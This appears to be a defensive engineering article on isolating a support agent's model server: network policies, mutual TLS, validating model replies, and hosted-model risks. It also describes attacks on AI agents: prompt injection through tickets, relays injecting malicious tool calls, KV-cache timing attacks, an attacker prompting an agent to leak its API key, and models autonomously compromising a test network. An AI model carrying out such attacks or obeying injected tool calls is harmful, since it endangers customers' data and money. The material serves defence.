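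A malformed picture could still exploit a flaw in the fetcher's decoder, but the attacker would then control a program that holds no credentials and handles only customers' pictures. The runtime's ordinary code, not the model, must decide which links to fetch. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the model's replies could make the fetcher send customer data to the attacker's website by including the data in the requested address.

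### A network policy, line by line

Kubernetes enforces zone boundaries through network policies. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Network Policies*, pods in a namespace without any policy can send and receive all traffic. The following policy protects the model server.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: only-gateway-may-connect
  namespace: model-server
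spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: model-gateway
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8443
```

- The first two lines tell Kubernetes what kind of object this is.
- Under "metadata", the policy gets a name and a namespace. It applies only to pods in the namespace "model-server".
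- "podSelector: {}" is an empty filter, which selects every pod in that namespace, including pods that someone adds later.
- "policyTypes" lists incoming traffic (Ingress) and outgoing traffic (Egress). For the selected pods, Kubernetes now denies both unless a rule allows them. Leaving out the Egress line would be a serious mistake. Kubernetes assumes Ingress when the list is missing, but adds Egress only if the policy contains egress rules, and this one has none. All outgoing traffic would stay open.
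- "ingress" and "from" begin the only exception. The caller must be in the namespace "model-gateway" and must carry the label "app: gateway".
- "ports" limits the exception to TCP port 8443, where the proxy listens. vLLM's own port stays closed to other machines, as do any ports that its components open on their own.
- No "egress" section follows, so the pods can't open connections to anything outside. Kubernetes still allows replies on connections that the gateway opened.

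In the exception, the "podSelector" under "from" has no dash before it, so it belongs to the same entry as "namespaceSelector", and a caller must match both. Adding a dash would make it a separate entry, and the policy would then admit every pod in the gateway's namespace and any pod labelled "app: gateway" in the model server's own namespace.

An operator can trust the namespace label more than the pod label. Kubernetes sets the namespace label itself and nobody can change it, but anyone allowed to create pods in the gateway's namespace can attach "app: gateway" to one. Permission to create pods there is therefore enough to call the model server.

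Policies only add permissions, so this one can't override a second policy in the namespace that allows all traffic. For that reason, only administrators should be able to write policies there. The gateway's namespace needs a matching egress rule because Kubernetes requires both ends to allow a connection.

### Where a network policy has no effect

Kubernetes relies on a network plugin to filter traffic. If the plugin doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes stores the policy but nothing enforces it. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, Flannel, the default plugin in Virtuozzo's clusters up to Kubernetes version 1.29, doesn't enforce policies. The company switched to Cilium, which does, from version 1.30. An operator can check whether a policy is enforced by trying to connect to the model server from a pod outside the gateway's namespace. Kubernetes has no function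 for logging blocked connections, so a failed attempt is the simplest evidence that the policy works.

A pod that starts before the network plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, so the policy should be in place before the model server starts. Depending on the plugin, a new policy may not close connections that are already open, so an operator responding to a break-in should replace the pod as well as tighten the policy.

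By design, a pod and its own node can always connect to each other. The policy above therefore might not block the metadata service on platforms where it responds from the node itself, so operators should test the service's address from inside the pod. They should also require IMDSv2 session tokens and limit the machine's cloud role to reading approved models.

Host networking leaves a wider gap. An operator can let a pod use the node's network address instead of its own, sometimes for speed. Kubernetes does not define how network policies affect these pods. In the most common implementation, the network plugin ignores the pods when it applies policy filters and treats their traffic as the node's. A model server running this way may be unprotected even if its namespace has a correct policy.

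Fast GPU links also bypass the policy. When a model runs on several machines, the machines constantly exchange intermediate results, often over a separate network card. NVIDIA's *Cloud Orchestration* notes that pods typically use such secondary networks for high performance. According to KubeVirt, a project for running virtual machines on Kubernetes, ordinary network policies apply only to the default network interface. An extension called MultiNetworkPolicy covers the other interfaces if the plugin implements it.

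Even then, much of the traffic bypasses the part of the operating system where software filters work. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card copy data directly between machines' memory. OKD, a community version of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, documents several ways to give a pod an RDMA device, including moving the node's own network device into the pod. According to Inavolu and Hasan, neither TLS nor the operating system's built-in network encryption covers this path. In their example, one machine processes a prompt and sends its KV cache, the working data it computed from the prompt, unencrypted to a second machine that writes the reply. Someone who taps the cable, controls a switch or shares the network could read it.

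Inavolu and Hasan propose encrypting traffic with MACsec, a standard for encrypting individual network links, running in the network card's hardware. In their system, each machine advertises whether its card supports both RDMA and MACsec, and Kubernetes places the pod on a machine that supports both. The encryption keeps out an attacker with access to the cable, but a compromised GPU machine can still use the link.

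The range of allowed ports can't be narrowed much either. According to an answer in vLLM's user forum, *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, vLLM chooses its internal ports as it runs, so an operator can't list them in advance. Some of them accept connections from anyone. The flow table therefore allows traffic on all ports between machines that serve the same model and none from outside. The company has to treat that group of machines as one component and assume that an intruder on one controls the rest.

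### Mutual TLS between the gateway and the model server

The network policy identifies the gateway by its labels and address. Mutual TLS gives the proxy a stronger check of the gateway's identity. In ordinary TLS, which protects most websites, the server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a cryptographic key. In mutual TLS, the client must also prove its identity this way.

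The company runs its own certificate authority, a service that signs certificates for its programs. Each program holds a private key that it never sends to anyone. A connection from the gateway to the proxy then goes as follows:

1. The gateway and the proxy each send fresh random data, from which both compute the same encryption key. Everything after this step travels encrypted.
2. The proxy sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far. It also asks for the gateway's certificate.
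3. The gateway checks that the company's authority signed the certificate, that it hasn't expired, that it names the model server and that the signature matches.
4. The gateway sends its own certificate and signature, and the proxy makes the same checks.
5. The proxy looks up the name in its list of permitted callers, which contains only the gateway. If the name isn't there, the proxy closes the connection.

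Operators can easily omit the last step. Every program in the company has a certificate from the same authority, so a proxy that accepted any valid certificate would let the media fetcher use the model. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) similarly says that a token valid for the inference service should not automatically work for tools.

Mutual TLS is safer than an API key if the model server is compromised. The gateway sends an API key with every request, so an intruder on the server can copy it and use it anywhere else it is accepted. With mutual TLS, the private key never leaves the gateway, so the intruder sees only the certificate, which can't be used to authenticate without that key.

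Neither Kubernetes policies nor vLLM's API key provides any of this. Operators usually add mutual TLS with a proxy at each end or with a service mesh, which is software that runs a proxy beside every pod and renews the proxies' certificates. Mutual TLS does not check the contents of requests, so if a customer's ticket causes the runtime to send a harmful prompt, the prompt still reaches the model over a correctly authenticated connection.

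### Network rules or identity

The design uses both network rules and certificates, but security specialists disagree about which should primarily enforce the boundary. The answer affects which one an operator with limited time should set up first.

In its April 2026 guidance, Anthropic tells organisations to give every program its own cryptographic identity and to make each service accept connections only from named callers. It calls network segmentation "a backstop". Anthropic reasons that AI models can now find and exploit flaws without getting tired, so a defence that only makes an attack tedious, such as an extra machine to pass through, loses most of its value against them.

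Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a longer guide in May. The announcement describes three levels of maturity and doesn't rank identity-based isolation against segmentation, but summaries of the guide do. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) describes identity-based isolation as the primary control and segmentation as the backstop, as in the April text. An attacker who reaches a network boundary will get through it if the services behind it accept any caller. Pomerium sells identity-based access control, so it has an interest in this ranking. Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* adds that agents cross network boundaries in normal work, which makes the boundary a poor place to tell good traffic from bad. Mutual TLS belongs to the guide's middle level.

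The test that Anthropic's guide applies to each control is whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* lists network segmentation among the controls that only create friction. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critique of the guide, calls its security advice competent and this test its most useful idea, but objects that the guide names no authors or sources. The critique also doubts that attackers have unlimited patience, because they too must pay for the model's output.

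The same test can also support network segmentation, because Anthropic lists "network paths that do not exist" among the defences that hold against a patient attacker, and a default-deny rule removes paths. Abrams (2026), writing for Akamai, which sells segmentation software, recommends fine-grained segmentation so that unauthorised paths don't exist. He wants the rules tied to a program's cryptographic identity instead of its network address. Both he and Anthropic would check who is calling, but they differ on whether the network or the receiving service should do it.

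Agents also worsen a weakness in identity checks. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that a compromised agent can have a valid identity, run on a trusted device, and pass every check. An intruder who controls the support agent's runtime also has its certificate, which the refund tool will accept.

For the model server, there is a stronger case for network rules than for checking callers at the receiving end, for two reasons. First, vLLM's coordination ports, its optional gRPC interface and the open sockets in SGLang have no login, and some of them run whatever they receive. A proxy can't protect a port that the caller reaches directly. Second, an intruder can send stolen data to an internet server they control, which will accept any caller, so only an egress rule can stop the transfer.

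Identity matters more for the refund tool and the ticket database, because the runtime must be able to reach both and no network rule can separate them from it. The refund tool has to check which program is calling, what that program is allowed to do, and the amount of each refund.

The effort required also affects the choice. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that many large enterprises still struggle to implement segmentation, and that their older systems often can't support modern identity methods. Anthropic describes full adoption of its approach as a multi-year programme. Isolating a model server is a much smaller job than segmenting a whole company network. The server is usually new, it has one caller, and a short policy describes its traffic. An operator can write that policy on the first day and add certificates later.

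### The model server's blast radius before and after

On the flat network, the support agent's four programs could each connect to the other three, which makes 12 possible connections. The zoned design keeps two of these, from the runtime to the database and to the refund tool. The runtime now reaches the model through the gateway.

The new design removes all three of the original 12 connections that started at the model server. In the earlier design, an intruder who controlled the model server could follow connections and credentials to all five nodes. Now the intruder can reach only the model server itself. The table compares the two designs in this scenario.

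| | Flat network | Zoned design |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket database | Can connect, and needs a password or a flaw | No connection |
| Refund tool | Can connect, and needs a token or a flaw | No connection, but can propose refunds through the model's replies |
| Payment account | Exposed once the refund tool or the runtime falls | Exposed to refunds that pass the tool's own checks |
| Agent runtime | Can attack it directly and write the replies it acts on | Can only write the replies it acts on |
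| Cloud role | Can collect its credentials from the metadata service | Blocked, if a test from the pod confirms it |
| Internet | Open | Closed, except through replies to customers |
| Prompts | Can read all of them | Can read all of them |

The count of one leaves out damage done through the model server's output. The runtime reads everything the model server writes and can reach the database, the refund tool and the payment account, so including this path brings the count back to five out of five. Zoning can't remove the path, because the agent needs the model's replies to work. It does limit the intruder to requesting actions that the runtime and the tools will carry out.

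How much this separation limits the damage depends on the limits in the tools. Suppose the refund tool pays at most the price of the order, once per order, and no more than $2,000 a day in total. An intruder who controls the model's replies can then cost the company up to $2,000 a day until someone notices. If the tool has no limits, the intruder can refund every order on file.

Customer data works in a similar way. Suppose the database holds 200,000 customers, the agent handles 300 tickets a day, and the runtime adds only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket. An intruder who stays for ten days sees at most 3,000 records, or 1.5% of the database. This limit depends on the runtime's code choosing the record, because if the model can look up any customer, the intruder can read the whole database one tool call at a time.

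Getting the data out is also harder. The intruder has no internet connection but can open a support ticket like any other customer and make the model answer it with other people's records. Limiting the length of replies and filtering for messages that contain several customers' details would slow this down.

Zoning the model server does much less to limit the damage from a compromised runtime. The intruder loses direct access to the internet and to vLLM's other ports, but still has the database password and the refund tool's certificate, and can still reach the payment account through that tool. The gateway is also a new target. Every prompt passes through it and it can change every reply, so an intruder who captures it gains nearly as much as by capturing the model server.

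All of this assumes that the intruder stays inside the model server's pod. The plugin enforces the policy from the node, so an intruder who breaks out of the pod and takes over the node may be able to switch the policy off.

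## What network separation leaves open

Zoning does not stop an intruder who controls the support company's model server from writing the replies that the agent runtime acts on. The defence against those replies has to be in the application zone, in the code that decides what a reply is allowed to trigger.

### Model replies as untrusted input

An agent runtime needs to check model replies before acting on them, just as a web server checks browser input, which the visitor may have altered. A harmful tool call may come from an intruder on the model server, a prompt injection in a ticket or a mistake by the model. The runtime can't tell which, so the same checks apply in all three cases.

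The runtime first checks the structure of the reply. It accepts a tool call only if the tool is on the agent's list, the call contains exactly the expected fields, and each value has the right type and a plausible size. vLLM can force a model's output into a given format, which prevents many malformed replies, but an intruder on the server can switch that off, so the check has to run in the application zone even if it repeats work. When a reply fails, the runtime should hand the ticket to a person, because repairing the call would mean guessing what an attacker's text was supposed to mean.

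A request to refund the wrong order can be perfectly well formed, so the company also needs a check on permission. The refund tool should decide from the rights of the customer who wrote the ticket, and ignore anything in the model's text about who the customer is or what a manager approved. For a customer who wants $60 back, the process could go as follows:

1. The customer logs in to write the ticket. The login service signs a short statement that names the customer and the ticket, and the runtime stores it where the model never sees it.
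2. The model's reply proposes a refund, with an order number and an amount.
3. The runtime checks the structure and calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the signed statement.
4. The refund tool verifies the signature and asks the payment provider for the original payment. The provider's record shows the customer number, the price and any earlier refund.
5. If the customer number matches, the order has had no refund, and the amount is within the price and the daily limit, the tool returns the money to the card that paid.

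The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The table shows how far an intruder who writes the replies would get.

| Request in the model's reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Call a tool that exports customer records | The runtime refuses, because the tool is not on the agent's list |
| Pay a refund into a new bank account | The runtime refuses, because the call has an extra field |
| Refund another customer's order | The refund tool refuses, because the customer number doesn't match |
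| Refund $600 on a $60 order | The refund tool refuses, because the amount is above the price |
| Refund the same order twice | The refund tool refuses, because the payment record shows the first refund |
| Refund the customer's own $60 order for no good reason | The refund tool pays |

The last request succeeds because no database records whether the goods arrived broken. The daily limit caps the loss. The money goes to customers who wrote tickets, so to profit, the intruder has to place real orders and pay for them first. The company can send larger refunds to a member of staff for approval. The approval screen should show the ticket and the payment record rather than a summary by the model, since the intruder could write that too.

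The signed statement also limits the damage if an intruder captures the runtime. The intruder can't refund an order with the runtime's certificate alone, because the refund tool also requires a statement for that customer, and the runtime holds statements only for open tickets.

### Tampered replies from hosted models

Companies that use a hosted model face the same problem when they reach it through an intermediary. Third-party services called routers or relays offer many providers' models through one address, often at lower prices or in regions that the providers don't serve. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains why they have so much power over an agent. The agent sends its request with a credential that the router issued. The router replaces that credential with one for its own account with the provider, forwards the request and returns the reply. The router can read all of this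 traffic, because one encrypted connection ends there and another begins. If it changes a tool call in the reply, the agent runs the changed version. The risk is greatest for coding agents, because their tools can run shell commands and install packages with the developer's own permissions.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. According to the summary in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), nine injected malicious tool calls, 18 abused credentials that passed through them, and two adapted their behaviour to evade detection. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, reports that one of the nine was among the 28 paid routers and eight were among the 400 free ones. Crosley also reports that the researchers found no major provider that signs its tool calls, and that none of the four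 agent frameworks they tested, including Claude Code and Codex, checked whether a reply had been altered in transit.

In a November study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent code and setup questions to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. This doesn't contradict the April figures, because if about 2% of relays tamper with tool calls, a sample of 20 will include none of them about two times in three. The sample also left out services that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English interface, and the researchers note that harmless, standalone questions may not trigger an attack aimed at agents with tools.

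Wu and colleagues did find a smaller fault that matters for the refund tool. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Disabling tools in a request therefore doesn't guarantee that the response will contain no tool calls, and Wu and colleagues advise developers to enforce tool permissions in the client application. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted for identical requests. The relays may have added hidden text to the prompt or only changed their accounting, and a customer can't tell which.

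Filtering replies for suspicious text is a weak defence. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* defines four levels of injection, from replacing the whole reply to having a language model polish the added text so that it blends in. A stronger defence would be for the provider to sign each reply, so that the runtime could detect any change a router made. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected memory that NEAR AI used, so that the client can verify the router's code before sending it anything.

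Both measures protect the reply only on its way from the model to the agent. If a prompt injection in a ticket leads the model to propose a harmful refund, the signature is still valid because the provider's model did produce that reply. A company that avoids unvetted routers therefore still needs the refund tool's checks.

### Container escape through GPU software

The network policy around the model server also depends on the server's software staying in its container. A container is an ordinary program, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, restricts what it can see of the machine. All containers on a machine normally share one kernel, and a model server also needs the GPU's driver, a large piece of privileged software. A flaw in the kernel or the driver can let an intruder escape the container.

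The software that connects containers to GPUs has had such a flaw. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs small helper programs, called hooks, while a container starts. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) describes how an attacker could use some of these hooks to run code with elevated permissions. It classes the flaw as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for its files in places an attacker can influence. The flaw's severity score is 9.0 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) states that an attacker could escape the container and gain full control of the host. It lists the Toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and NVIDIA's GPU Operator up to 25.3.0 as affected, with fixes in 1.17.8 and 25.3.1. CISA's assessment, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), recorded no exploitation as of 18 July 2025 but rated the technical impact as total.

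The flaw takes effect when a container starts, so the obvious danger is a container image from an untrusted source. The support company's import job already vets model files and should vet container images the same way. Cloud services that run customers' own images on shared GPU machines can't rely on vetting, so they need stronger isolation between customers.

Operators have several kinds of wall to choose from, and each protects against something different.

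| Method | What it separates | What stays exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The program's view of files, processes and network | The host's kernel and GPU driver | Very little |
| gVisor | The program from the host's kernel, by handling most kernel requests in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The GPU driver, which still receives the program's GPU requests | Slower kernel requests and file access, and support for only some driver versions |
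| MicroVM | Each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel | The software that runs the virtual machines, and the GPU's own hardware | Memory for every extra kernel, slower starts, and usually a whole GPU per machine |
| GPU partitioning | Memory and computing units within one GPU | The host's kernel and GPU driver | Fixed slice sizes, so a large model may not fit |
| Confidential computing | The workload's memory from the host and its administrators | The workload itself, if an intruder gets code running inside it | 1–3% of throughput when tuned, far more in some set-ups |

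GPU partitioning stops one tenant from reading another's GPU memory through normal use, but an intruder who escapes the container controls the host and every slice. A microVM gives more protection when the GPU is assigned only to it, because the driver and toolkit can then run inside it. In that setup, an intruder who used an escape like the one in 2025 would control the virtual machine but would still have to defeat the host's kernel.

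When a company rents GPUs, confidential computing protects it from whoever runs the machine. It does not protect the company from an attacker who exploits the model server, as the NEAR AI break-in showed.

The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on how the server works. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the newer B200 with and without the protection on the same physical host and found a loss of about 1–3% after tuning. With standard model-serving software the loss was 30–40%, which Asad and Grunseid attribute to avoidable configuration choices. They work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure, but they also published the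 high one.

They trace the overhead to two sources. Each operation that involves the host adds a fixed delay, which matters less when the server handles many requests in one batch. Traffic between GPUs adds overhead in proportion to its volume because the GPUs encrypt it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the throughput gap stayed fairly stable, but that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected, which matters for capacity planning.

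The protection slows model loading the most, because every byte of the weights has to cross the encrypted boundary. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a server that kept swapping models in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without the protection, which means the protected server lost 31–41%. The support company keeps a single model loaded all day, so its loss would be close to the low figure, if it needed this protection at all.

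The support company already keeps other programs off its GPU machines. This is also its easiest way to limit the damage from a container escape, because an intruder who gets out finds no other application on the machine to attack. The intruder still gains the machine's cloud role, its credential for the Kubernetes cluster and the ability to tamper with the network plugin. The company should therefore repeat the deny rules in the cloud provider's firewall, which software on the machine can't change as long as the cloud role has no permission to edit it. The firewall has to let the machine reach the Kubernetes control interface and the model file store, so an intruder who escapes can use two connections that the pod didn't have.

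### Timing leaks from a shared cache

Tenants who share a model server can leak prompts to one another without any break-in, because of an optimisation that nearly every operator wants. A model must process the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and the server stores the results in the KV cache. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those results and compute only the rest.

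Agents benefit greatly. Suppose the support agent's instructions and tool descriptions take 6,000 tokens and a ticket takes 500. The model processes 6,500 tokens for the first request but only 500 for each later ticket, which saves 92% and makes the reply start noticeably sooner.

An attacker who can send prompts to the same server can use that speed to learn what other people have sent. The attacker guesses how someone else's prompt begins and times the reply. A fast start means that the guess is in the cache, so somebody has recently sent that text. The attacker then extends the guess and tries again. A six-digit order number has a million possible values, but an attacker who can check one digit at a time needs at most 60 guesses. Servers that match the cache only in blocks of several tokens make each step harder, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once.

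According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), Song and colleagues developed the first such attack in 2024. It reconstructed tokens from vLLM's prefix cache by timing the first token of each reply. *Mirage* (2026) describes two more attacks. InputSnatch recovered other users' inputs from timing alone, with no inside knowledge of the service, and PromptPeek leaked prompts by testing candidate continuations on a server that several tenants shared. Attackers have also rebuilt templated prompts one field at a time. A support agent's prompts follow this pattern when the runtime fills in a name, an address and an order.

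The support company's customers would find this difficult, because the runtime puts its own instructions first and the ticket system makes the reply's timing harder to measure. Another application on the same model server is better placed, because it can write the whole prompt and time the reply directly. Load also disturbs the measurement, and *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies how the attack becomes less reliable when requests compete for the hardware. An operator can't rely on load for protection, though, because an attacker can wait until the server is quiet.

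The direct remedy is to give each tenant a separate cache. In vLLM, a request can carry a value called a cache salt, and the server reuses results only between requests with the same salt. The gateway should set the salt from the caller's certificate and overwrite any value the application sends. Otherwise, an attacker could send another tenant's salt.

*Mirage* notes that this separation gives up the savings from shared prefixes, but the size of the loss depends on who counts as a tenant. With one cache per application, the support agent keeps its entire saving, and only other applications lose access to its cache. With one cache per ticket, the server processes the instructions afresh for each ticket, but if a ticket takes five calls to the model, the last four reuse the work of the first. At 300 tickets a day, the server then processes 1.8 million tokens of instructions, compared with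 9 million without a cache. The extra processing from using one cache per ticket is reasonable when prompts contain medical or financial records. For ordinary support, one cache per application is probably enough.

Researchers have looked for a compromise with less overhead. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), tries to detect private content and shares only the rest. This protects private content only if the detector recognises it, for example by identifying an unfamiliar string as a patient number. Another idea is to delay fast replies so they look like slow ones, but the user then loses the time the cache saved. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines the limits of hiding cache hits in this way. Delaying only the first token may not be enough, because *Mirage* assumes an attacker who watches the timing of the whole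 reply.

Separate prefix caches do not prevent other leaks. Some gateways keep a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning, and *Governing the KV Cache* says that semantic caches need their own form of protection. *Mirage* also lists attacks that use the lengths of tokens in encrypted replies or the timing of speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several words ahead.

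### Segmentation against AI attackers

The zoned design assumes that an intruder needs an open path or a flaw to move between zones. AI models have become much better at finding both. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

Zero Energy, an AISI test network, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier test network, it had no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its defences. The corporate, management and research systems each had their own Active Directory forest, an independent set of Windows accounts and permissions. Administrators worked from a dedicated workstation, the systems signed or encrypted their internal traffic,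 and the machines ran automated endpoint protection. The models started on a computer with network access but had no account. To gain control of the research systems, they had to obtain a value derived from the research administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

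Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off because it didn't work well with the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network offers fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

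The test condition that mattered most for zoning was a configuration error in the network's router, which let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside. They could use these to reach protected internal services and domain controllers, the servers that manage Windows accounts, without first compromising the outward-facing machines. Because a boundary the designers had relied on was not in force, the test doesn't show whether the models would have crossed a working one. The error is still a good reason to test every deny rule from the side it should block, as the support company does when it tries to reach the model server from an unauthorised pod.

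Behind that boundary, the models could connect to services that required a login, as an ordinary network permits. Neither the logins nor the separate forests kept the models out. The support company has only a few such connections, including those to the proxy in front of vLLM, the gateway and the refund tool. An operator should now assume that an attacker with a few hundred dollars may find a new flaw in any program that has to accept their connection, or in the kernel or GPU driver under it. That strengthens the case for removing connections rather than guarding them, and for keeping the remaining programs small.

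Zoning may also help defenders detect and respond to an intruder, which the test did not cover. The attacks took many hours, and a defender could have used that time. On a flat network, an intruder's probing looks like normal traffic. If a model server never needs to open a connection, a single attempt is reason enough to raise an alarm and replace the pod. For that, the company needs a network plugin or firewall that logs blocked connections, and someone who responds at night. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The result also doesn't show that such a team would stop the attack.

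The institute plans a more direct test. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of Zero Energy will strengthen network isolation and start models from two positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing results from the two positions should separate skill at breaking in from skill at lateral movement, which zones are meant to hinder.

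Attackers may soon have similar tools. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on the institute's estimate that they trail the strongest models by four to six months. Anyone will be able to run those models without a provider's safeguards or monitoring. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could already compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days, and to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

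## What a stolen model API key gives an attacker

If the support company replaced its model server with a hosted model API, the harm from a stolen credential would depend on the type of credential. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic issue API keys that work only on their own platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models through their clouds, and a customer may call those models with a cloud credential that also gives access to databases, file storage and virtual machines.

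A thief can do five kinds of harm, and most of them are worse with a cloud credential.

| Harm | With a model provider's key | With a cloud credential |
|---|---|---|
| Running up the bill | The thief can use every model the key permits | The thief may also switch on new AI services and rent GPU machines |
| Exhausting the quota | The company's own requests start to fail | The same, and the thief may request a larger quota at the company's expense |
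| Reading or changing stored data | Files and other data on the provider's platform, if the key covers them | Also the company's databases and file storage |
| Attacking third parties | The thief uses the models to attack other people's systems | The thief can also attack from the company's own machines |
| Moving further into the company | Only through passwords and keys found in the stored data | As far as the credential's permissions allow, and further if the thief can raise them |

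### Running up the bill

In May 2024, researchers at Sysdig gave the name LLMjacking to the use of stolen credentials to run AI models on a victim's account. In the first case they documented, attackers broke into a system through a flaw in its web framework, took its Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024), the attackers' tools worked with a reverse proxy, which could let them sell access to the models without showing buyers the credentials. Sysdig found that the attackers' script could check credentials for ten AI services, and estimated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day.

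By 2026 the trade in stolen model access had specialised. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business Mandiant, describes a market in which some groups break into companies and others run "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. One mixer, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google infers from the price that Jet Night can profit only with stolen keys.

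An attacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. If those calls account for the whole sum, each cost a little under $2, which suggests the attacker used expensive models and long texts. In other incidents, charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying totals reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. Mandiant sees cases serious enough for a victim to call in outside help, so typical losses are probably smaller.

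A stolen key can cost a small firm far more than it normally spends. In February 2026, a team of three developers in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month incurred about $82,000 in charges in two days. Maruccia's account, *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, relies on a Reddit post by one of the developers, who said that Google had offered no reduction. KPMG, citing news coverage, adds that a default setting in Google Cloud could give old keys for services such as Maps access to Gemini, Google's family of models. Developers had published some of those keys on the internet, so thieves could gain access to Gemini through a key that nobody at the company had changed.

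Some attackers deliberately generate usage to harm the victim financially, which the security company CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting". According to Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, it was the most common technique CrowdStrike observed in the "impact" category of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that an attacker stole an API key from one of its researchers' agents and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or roughly $29,000 a day. In March 2026, the researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, with a dashboard that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had built the dashboard by prompting an AI model, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the dashboard open to the internet for several days.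 The attacker found it and prompted an agent to reveal its API key. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, and the key worked only for public models. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information.

### Exhausting the quota

Providers limit how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a minute or a day. These quotas limit what a thief can use, but the company's own requests usually count towards the same total, so a thief who uses up the quota can stop the support agent from answering tickets. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) lists exhausted quotas and disruption among the harms possible even when the attacker steals no data.

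A thief can exhaust a quota quickly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes an attacker who sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or almost 1,700 a second. Suppose the support company's quota is 1,000 requests a minute and its agent needs ten of them. At the CrowdStrike attacker's rate, the thief would use up each minute's quota in less than a second, and most of the agent's requests would fail until someone revoked the key.

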